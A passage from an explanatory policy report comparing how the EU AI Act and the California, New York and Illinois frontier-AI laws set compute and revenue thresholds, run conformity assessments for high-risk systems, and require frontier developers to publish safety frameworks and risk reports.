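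A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, 16,000 chips would need about 53 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model. A regulator could use this method to check a developer's figure against its chip purchases or cloud bills.

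The formula covers only the main training run, and the Commission wants providers to include most other computing that improves the model:

| Counted in the EU | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
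| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one |
| | Training separate models that score this one's answers |
| | Research that helps only by teaching the staff something |

Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider could honestly report 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that actually used 1.17 × 10^25, and the model would stay out of the top tier.

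### How a model enters the EU's top tier

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as a systemic-risk model. Either it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission finds that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations.

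A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate computing power before a large training run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring the total, including after release, because later training can push the model over the threshold.

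With its notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the best models, which the provider can support with actual or forecast test results. The provider cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still has risks that someone must manage. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

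This rebuttal should become easier for a model of a given size as the leading models improve. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to produce the evidence, but it would have a fair case today, since xAI used about 13 times as much computing to train Grok-3, released in February 2025.

Designation works in the other direction. The Commission can place a model in the tier on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* page reproduces. They include:

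- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, including special ones such as biological sequences;
- its results in tests, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end-users.

According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Meeting this one criterion does not by itself put the model in the tier. The annex does not assign weights to the criteria, so the Commission has to make an overall judgement, much as it does when it adds uses to the high-risk list.

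A criterion based on reach could cover models that are far from the technical frontier. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It argues that some risks, such as those from biased answers, grow with the number of users regardless of how advanced the model is. A less advanced model behind a popular companion chatbot might therefore be classified as posing systemic risk, although companion chatbots are not on the Act's high-risk list.

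A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model as required, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. The AI Office seems to have at least a provisional view of which providers belong on that list. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026, included extra questions for providers in the top tier.

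Companies that modify someone else's model seldom become its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at a modification that uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

### Large frontier developers in three states

California, New York and Illinois use essentially the same definitions. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Anyone who has trained a frontier model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue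 in the previous calendar year.

Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a big company from avoiding the top tier by training its models in a small subsidiary. The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a start-up whose sales pass $500 million in February stays in the lighter tier until the following January.

New York's original act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on frontier models in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. The original definition also included models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Legislators dropped both provisions to match California, but unlike California, they exempted New York universities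 engaged in academic research.

The change matters most for companies that have raised a lot of money but sell little. A spending test would have put such a company in the top tier when it trained its first frontier model, whereas the revenue test does so only once the company earns enough from customers.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a test that combines computing power with revenue or spending in its June 2026 framework for legislation, written mainly for the US federal government (Anthropic, 2026). The test would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The test would cover Anthropic itself, but the company also has a commercial interest in rules that apply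 to its competitors, and the spending criterion would cover rivals that have little revenue.

The table applies each test to four invented developers. All their revenue comes from AI, and the first two each spent over $100 million on computing for their largest model.

| Developer | EU top tier | Top tier in the three states | New York's original act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
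| Established firm: model of 2 × 10^26, revenue of $5 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Investor-funded start-up: model of 2 × 10^26, revenue of $50 million, research spending of $2 billion | Yes | No, lighter duties | Yes | Yes |
| Mid-sized firm: model of 3.6 × 10^25, revenue of $800 million | Yes, unless its rebuttal succeeds | No | No | Yes |
| Small firm: model of 4 × 10^24 distilled from a rival's frontier model, revenue of $20 million | Only by designation | No | No | No |

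Even New York's original act would not have covered the small firm, because the firm had not spent $100 million. Dropping distillation from the definition therefore mattered mainly for models from developers that had already spent that much.

### How many models and firms are covered

The most detailed public count is from mid-2025, when Epoch AI listed 33 models above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. They came from 12 developers, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, ByteDance and Mistral. Epoch estimated that only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models were above the EU threshold.

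Epoch estimated most of these figures because developers often don't publish them, and it rated only 9 of the 33 as high-precision. Where it lacked details about the training, it estimated compute from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell whether a model near the threshold should be in the tier.

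Epoch's count also differs from the number of models in the legal tier. Epoch included a Meta model that was still in training, and it listed OpenAI's o1 separately from GPT-4o, although o1 was probably built on a model of that kind. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, so some of Epoch's separate entries may legally count as one model.

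The numbers are growing quickly:

| Threshold | Count in mid-2025 | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 33 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 | 2 | About 30 by the start of 2027, over 200 by the start of 2030 |

The first projection is from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, and the second is from Epoch AI, which extrapolated past trends. If Epoch is right, about 30 models now exceed the states' threshold, and the number will nearly double each year. Epoch counts only models it considers notable, so the total is probably higher.

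The number of firms should grow more slowly than the number of models, since one developer can release several models a year. New York will probably publish the first official list of large frontier developers, because its regulator must name those that file the disclosure statements the law requires from January 2027.

### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

The EU's top tier was meant to be small. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said systemic-risk models came from "a handful of companies". The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that their measures would apply to 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Epoch's list already had 12 developers in mid-2025, not counting any behind the 22 uncertain models.

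France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns of the technology's dangers, also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number by a delegated act and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

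Better algorithms, by contrast, are an argument for lowering the threshold. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves each year. Two years later, training a model as capable as the 400-billion-parameter one would take 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. The newer model should still be regulated if the older one was dangerous enough to require it.

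Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the tier is for. The EU defines its tier by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise as those models improve. One reason the European Commission gave for this approach is that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. Companies could, for example, fix the software flaws that today's models can find. Such adaptation is plausible for cyberattacks but less so for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

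The states' threshold is harder to reconcile with their definition of risk. They define catastrophic risk in absolute terms, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. A model that could contribute to such an incident doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one, so the states' threshold should fall as algorithms improve. Anthropic has proposed a threshold ten times lower than theirs.

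Legislators foresaw that the 10^25 threshold would need changing. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls it an "initial threshold" to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with tests of capability. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a report for the Joint Research Centre, propose regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Regular reviews would also suit developers, who need to know the threshold before planning a training run that may last months.

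### What training compute leaves out

Distillation is the clearest gap. Suppose a firm uses the 400-billion-parameter model to write a trillion tokens of training text. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 8 × 10^23 operations. The firm then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, made up of that text and other data, which takes another 2.7 × 10^24 operations. The total of 3.5 × 10^24 is well below the EU threshold, even though the smaller model benefits from the larger one, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train.

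The Commission's broad view of what counts as a model may close part of this gap, because a smaller version that a provider distils from its own large model may count as a later stage of the same model. This does not apply to a rival that distils the large model, and the rival may never become a frontier developer under the state laws.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works, is a smaller problem because both the EU and the states count the computing power it uses. The 400-billion-parameter model would cross the states' threshold if its developer used another 6.5 × 10^25 operations on such training. But the simple formula can understate the computing power used, since the model may generate many attempts for each one it learns from. Developers also often decide on this training late, which makes the total harder to predict.

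No law counts the computing a model does when people use it. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each problem, so two models with the same training compute can perform very differently. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of "reasoning" models such as o1 from their test scores.

Changes that make a model more dangerous may also need very little computing. A company could remove a model's safety training, or train it further on cyberattacks, with a tiny fraction of the computing needed to reach the one-third threshold that would make it a provider in the EU. The state laws are less clear about when a company that modifies a model is covered. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the laws apply to them.

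The EU's top tier and the states' definition of a frontier model cover only general models, which excludes specialised ones. Yet a model that designs proteins or viruses might be more useful to someone making a weapon than a general assistant would be. Epoch looked for biological models above 10^25 operations and found none, but lowering that threshold alone would not be enough to include them. The Commission can consider biological sequences when it designates a model, but only if the model is general-purpose.

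### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of this and still argue that no other measure is available early enough. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, when nobody can test the model and it has earned no revenue. An authority that hears of a large training run at that stage has months to prepare. Erben et al. nevertheless want the rules to say more clearly when a developer can be reasonably certain that it will cross the threshold.

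Compute is also expensive, which keeps most small firms and universities out of the tier. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch put its training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 operations. A developer could stay below the threshold by using less compute, but the model would usually be weaker. By contrast, a company may be able to avoid the high-risk tier for AI systems just by describing its product differently.

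The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but considers it the most suitable approach for now. On this view, compute is a first filter, and authorities correct its mistakes afterwards. In the EU, rebuttal can remove models that don't belong in the tier, and designation can add models that the threshold misses. The state laws have neither procedure, so only legislators can correct the threshold.

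Even in the EU, the two procedures are unlikely to work equally well. A provider above the threshold has a strong incentive to prove that its model is harmless, because success ends its duties, while one below it has no reason to report that a small model performs unusually well, and the law does not currently require it to. The Commission has to find such models itself or rely on its scientific panel. It would probably learn of a popular model quickly but could easily miss one that a company uses only internally.

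### Regulating the company, or what the model can do

The states already regulate the company to some extent, since the weight of its duties depends on its revenue. Legislators could go further and replace the compute test with a spending test, which would cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI development. Such a law would cover distilled models and models that the company never releases, and nobody would have to decide where one model ends and the next begins. Spending appears in company accounts, which auditors already check.

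But money is an even less direct sign of danger than compute. A firm that spends $2 billion on self-driving cars may never build a model that could help with a weapon, while a lab spending $50 million may distil one that could. Anthropic's proposal keeps the compute test partly to exclude companies like the self-driving firm, but it would not cover the lab either. California still has to settle some of these questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

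A threshold based on tested capability would address the danger most directly. A model that gave expert-level help with a biological weapon in a test would be in the top tier regardless of its size, training method or developer's revenue. Anthropic suggests that such a threshold may make sense as the computing power needed to train dangerous models falls. The EU could introduce one without new legislation, because the Commission can add benchmarks to the classification rules by delegated act. To prepare for such work, the Joint Research Centre published six outside studies on measuring the compute, capabilities and risks of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission (2025).

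But someone would have to choose and run the tests. A model's score depends on how hard the testers try, which tools they give it and how long they let it work. A developer that tests its own model has an incentive to try less hard, which is a form of the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues describe. Tests also become outdated as models improve, so regulators would have to replace them regularly. Full results are available only after training, so a law that relied on them would still need a threshold for compute or spending to determine which developers must test.

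## What a high-risk system must pass before sale

A provider must meet seven sets of requirements before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU: risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy and security. It must also prove in writing that the system complies. The provider of a CV-ranking tool checks this proof itself, and no authority or outside assessor has to see it before employers start using the tool. The duties for listed uses don't apply until December 2027, so no provider has yet had to go through the whole procedure.

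### Designing and testing the tool

The provider starts with risk management, which continues for as long as the tool is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The CV-ranking tool might rank older applicants lower without good reason, or a recruiter might misuse it by rejecting everyone outside the top five without reading their CVs. The provider is responsible only for risks it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it need not address where an employer advertises its jobs.

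The provider must test the tool against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. This stops the provider from deciding what counts as a pass after seeing the results, but it still chooses the thresholds.

The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider records where the data came from, how it prepared them and how it looked for bias. To find bias against an ethnic minority, the provider has to know which applicants belong to that minority, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. The AI Act allows the provider to use it if no other data will do and the provider deletes it after correcting the bias. The EU's Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. The permission may help prevent the kind of data gaps that weakened many of New York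 City's bias audits.

The tool must also log its operation automatically. Whoever controls the logs, the provider or the employer, must normally keep them for at least six months. If a rejected applicant brings a case after eight months, this evidence may therefore be gone.

To allow human oversight, the provider must design the tool so that the recruiter can understand its limits, override its ranking and stop it. The provider must also account for people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated results. The employer must assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. For remote biometric identification, two people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities.

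Finally, the tool must be accurate, robust and secure against attacks such as tampering with its training data. If it keeps learning after sale, the provider must deal with feedback loops, such as the tool learning from recruiters' choices that its own rankings had influenced.

### The technical file and the quality system

The provider collects its evidence in the technical documentation, which it must finish before sale and then keep up to date. Small firms and small mid-caps may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The provider also writes instructions for deployers, which must state the tool's accuracy, the circumstances that could make it less accurate or cause harm, and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups.

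Besides the file on the tool, the provider needs a quality management system for the company. Its written procedures must cover testing, handling data, managing changes and reporting incidents, and define the responsibilities of managers and staff. The text of the Act published by Osborne Clarke requires the provider to keep both sets of documents available to authorities for ten years after the tool goes on sale.

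### Two ways to check conformity

The CV-ranking tool goes through internal control, the Annex VI procedure reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's page *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the legal requirements, examines the technical documentation to see whether the tool meets them too, and verifies that it developed the tool as the documentation describes. Every listed use outside biometrics follows this procedure, including credit scoring, marking exams and helping judges.

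Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and continues to audit the quality management system. It must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't fix the problem in time.

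| | Biometric systems | Other listed uses | Regulated products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Face recognition | CV ranking | Software that detects skin cancer |
| Who checks | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the official standards | The provider | Whoever the product's own law requires |
| Longest validity of a notified body's certificate | Four years | No certificate | Five years |

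According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider of a biometric system may use internal control if it has applied harmonised standards, which are official European technical standards, or common specifications written by the Commission. If neither exists, the provider must go to a notified body. Once the standards are finished, an outside check will therefore be optional for many biometric systems. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

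Regulated products follow their own sector's procedure, and the assessor adds the AI requirements to its usual checks. A notified body that already assesses medical devices can begin assessing the AI inside them without a separate designation under the AI Act, but it must apply for one by 28 January 2028. If a product law lets manufacturers follow standards instead of using an outside assessor, manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI can do so only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

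### What the public can see

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the tool's compliance, and adds the CE mark. It then registers the tool in the EU database. Importers and distributors must check that the tool comes with the mark, the declaration and the instructions, but they don't have to test it.

The database will show the public much less than an authority can obtain:

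| Information | Public | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name, purpose and countries of sale | In the database | In the database |
| Short description of the inputs and how the system works | In the database | In the database |
| Declaration, instructions and any certificate | In the database | In the database |
| Technical documentation, including test results | No | On request |
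| Logs and training data | No | On request |
| Source code | No | On request, if other checks are not enough |

The instructions will probably be the most useful document for researchers, because they contain the provider's accuracy figures. A researcher could compare the figures for competing hiring tools but would not see the tests that produced them.

Some systems will not be listed publicly. Those for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section of the database that only authorities can read, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers. AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product does not have to be in the database.

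Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain more information than the public, but since the Omnibus they have had to request it from the market surveillance authority, which gets the documents from the company if necessary. This adds a step for an equality body investigating a complaint about a hiring tool, although the body can still ask the company directly if other laws give it that power.

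### After the sale

The provider must keep collecting data on how the tool performs, following a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to impose a standard template for this plan. In the Omnibus, the European Union replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Companies can now adapt their plans more easily, though authorities will find the plans harder to compare.

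A provider that has reason to think its tool breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and must tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. It has to tell the authorities only if the tool also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer that discovers such a risk must stop using the tool and inform the authority and the provider or distributor. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days, or sooner in the most serious cases.

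### The deployer's fundamental-rights assessment

A provider cannot know everything about where its tool will be used, so Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that uses the tool to rank job applicants must do this assessment, but an ordinary private employer need not. Both must tell applicants about the tool.

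The council describes how it will use the tool, how often and for how long, and which groups the tool could affect. It then sets out the specific risks to those groups, how people will oversee the tool, and what the council will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases and refer to the assessment it made under data protection law.

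The council sends its results to the market surveillance authority on a form that the AI Office is to design. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the assessment produces no score, and the council doesn't need the authority's approval to go ahead. Because the council is a public authority, it must also register its use of the tool in the EU database and include a summary of the assessment. Private banks and insurers don't have to register, so the public will learn little about their assessments.

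### When is a risk "acceptable"?

The provider may sell the CV-ranking tool only if the risk that remains after all its precautions "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and under internal control the provider makes the judgement. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, explains that EN 18228, the planned standard on risk management, puts safer design first among precautions, followed by protective measures and then information and training for users. This order doesn't establish when the remaining risk is low enough.

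Teichmann compares the test with "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from safety regulation. Under this principle, a company keeps reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Act's wording may be stricter, because it requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible" and does not mention cost. Teichmann also notes that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy.

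Suppose the CV-ranking tool selects women at 85% of the rate for men. A redesign could raise this to 95% but would miss more applicants whom recruiters later rate as strong. The original would pass the four-fifths rule that US regulators often use. The EU's AI Act sets no equivalent figure, so the provider has to decide whether 85% is acceptable and explain its reasons in a file that perhaps nobody else will read.

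*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) found that methods for assessing AI risk are often theoretical or limited to one field, and that researchers have not tested them thoroughly across different organisations.

### When is accuracy "appropriate"?

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) show that this leaves the provider to choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result is good enough. Their example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

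In an invented example of why the choice of metric matters, 20 of 10,000 people have melanoma. One program always answers "no melanoma", while another finds 90% of melanomas but also flags 5% of healthy people.

| Program | Melanomas found | False alarms | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Detects melanoma | 18 of 20 | 499 | 95.0% |

The useless program has the higher score. A provider could instead report the share of melanomas found. The second program does better on that measure, but only about 1 in 29 of the people it flags has the disease. No metric can settle whether the two missed cancers matter more than the 499 false alarms, because that is a medical and moral question.

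The test data also matter, because a test set may contain enough women and enough people with dark skin but very few women with dark skin. The program could then fail on that group with little effect on its overall score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the pass mark depends on the program's job. A program that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should do better than dermatologists, but a lower standard may be enough for one that only supplements visits to a family doctor.

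The accuracy of the CV-ranking tool is hard to measure because nobody can establish whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well, whereas doctors can later find out whether a mole was cancerous. The provider may therefore have to measure accuracy by how often the tool agrees with recruiters, in which case a tool that copies their prejudices would count as accurate.

The provider must state in the technical documentation which metrics it used, why they suit the system, and how accurate the system is for specific groups, so that an authority can at least challenge those claims.

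### The missing standards

EU product laws usually set the results companies must achieve and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. A provider doesn't have to follow these standards, but if it does, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standards cover. This presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. Without standards, each provider must decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" data or "appropriate" accuracy means, and it risks a fine if an authority disagrees.

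The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. Legislators cited the delay when they postponed the high-risk duties, because complying without standards would cost companies much more. The arrangements for designating notified bodies were also late.

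CEN and CENELEC published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others were still in development. The new dates don't depend on the standards being ready, so providers of listed systems could again face rules without finished standards in December 2027. If that happens, the Commission can write common specifications instead, which create the same presumption.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect that even the finished accuracy standard will explain how to choose and document metrics without saying what result is good enough, because EU standards bodies usually avoid moral questions and experts don't agree on acceptable error rates. So a provider could follow the standard and still sell a tool that many people would consider too inaccurate.

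### Should providers check themselves?

The best practical argument for internal control is the shortage of assessors. If every hiring, credit and exam tool had to be assessed by a notified body, providers could wait months. Providers must also repeat the assessment after each substantial modification, and software changes more often than lifts or gas boilers. Cost is a weaker argument, because the Commission's 2021 estimate of €3,000 to €7,500 for verification is only about 2% to 4% of the price of an average high-risk system. An outside assessor might charge more, however, and small firms would have the most trouble affording it.

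Defenders of self-assessment can add that the provider knows its system better than any outside assessor, and that signing the declaration makes it liable to fines. But the provider also decides how much risk is acceptable when other people bear that risk. Manufacturers of simple products such as wheelchairs also assess themselves, but customers soon notice if a wheelchair collapses. A rejected applicant can't see that a tool ranks people like them too low, so complaints are unlikely to reveal a poor assessment.

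A notified body that can inspect the data and run its own tests could catch errors that the provider missed or preferred to ignore. But it would still have to apply the same undefined words, and a provider that chooses and pays its own assessor may look for a lenient one.

The Commission can extend Annex VII to other listed uses without new legislation. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Nobody will know how well internal control works unless authorities request providers' technical documentation and repeat some of the tests.

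## What frontier developers must assess, report and publish

The provider of a CV-ranking tool may check its own product, but the AI Act sets the requirements. Developers of the most powerful models write many of their own requirements. They describe in a document how they will assess and limit severe risks, and the law then requires them to follow it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frontier laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds that all of them involve such a document. The nine differ more in what the regulator and the public get to see.

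### The EU's framework and model report

Under the AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The Act contains little detail on how to do this. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts prepared and the AI Office published on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025).

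*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's safety chapter, requires developers that sign to write two main documents. The first is a company-wide safety and security framework. It describes how the developer tests its models and defines risk tiers, which here are levels of capability at which a model becomes more dangerous. For each tier, the developer sets out the safeguards it would need and estimates when it will reach that tier.

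The framework must also set out who in the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company might give oversight to a board committee, ownership to the executive who runs model development, and assurance to its internal auditors. The executive who wants to release a model would then not be the only person judging whether it is safe. Management must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

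A developer has four weeks to finish its framework after notifying the Commission that a model has reached the top tier, and must finish it at least two weeks before release. It then has five working days to give the AI Office the full text.

The second document, the model report, covers a particular model and gives the developer's analysis of the risks, the safeguards it has adopted and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must also describe the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. The American frontier laws cover the first three but not manipulation.

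A developer must give the AI Office the report before putting the model on the market, as BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. A developer acting in good faith can send a short interim version first and the rest up to 15 working days later. The Code does not require it to wait for the Office's approval. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

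The public receives much less. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive details. The signatory initially decides what is necessary, so it may publish very little if it considers publication unhelpful.

Developers that did not sign the Code still have the four duties, but they must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that these developers compare their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may face more requests for information. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, whether or not the developer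 signed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### California's three documents

California relies more on publication. Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including:

- the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that follow;
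- the use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- the risks from using models inside the company.

The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a developer that seldom hires outside assessors could comply by disclosing that. According to CSIS, legislators in July 2025 added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, but removed it before the final vote.

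The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The second document is a transparency report, due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can include all this in a system card, the technical description that many companies already publish with a model. The company also largely decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, because its own framework explains this.

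The third document summarizes "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. A large developer must send it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing.

A large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, or to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers do not appear in the penalty clause, although they must publish the basic transparency report.

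### What changes in New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy most of this, often word for word. These are the main differences in routine duties:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, with the attorney general |
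| Framework | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | As in California, from 2028 |
| Internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly | Developer chooses | Regulator must agree | Regulator must agree |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Format of risk summaries at release | Any | Any | Machine-readable |
| Maximum penalty after a first violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

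California and New York require frameworks covering the same ten topics, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks as identical. However, the words "in detail" in New York's law could matter in court, because they give the state's attorney general a basis for challenging a framework that is too vague. New York's regulator may also consider new reporting and publication duties, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks, without new legislation.

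Illinois's machine-readable summaries should help researchers compare models. The state will require developers to send internal-use summaries before it requires a framework, but most developers will already have a framework because of California's law.

### Who sees what

| | The company keeps | The regulator receives | The public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, signatories of the Code | Test data and working records, unless the AI Office requests them | Full framework and model reports | Summaries, where necessary for managing systemic risk |
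| California | Full risk assessments and unredacted documents | Summaries of internal-use assessments | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions |
| New York | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As in California, plus a list of registered developers |
| Illinois | As in California | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 | As in New York, plus the redacted audit report |

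Developers also report serious incidents to the regulator under separate rules.

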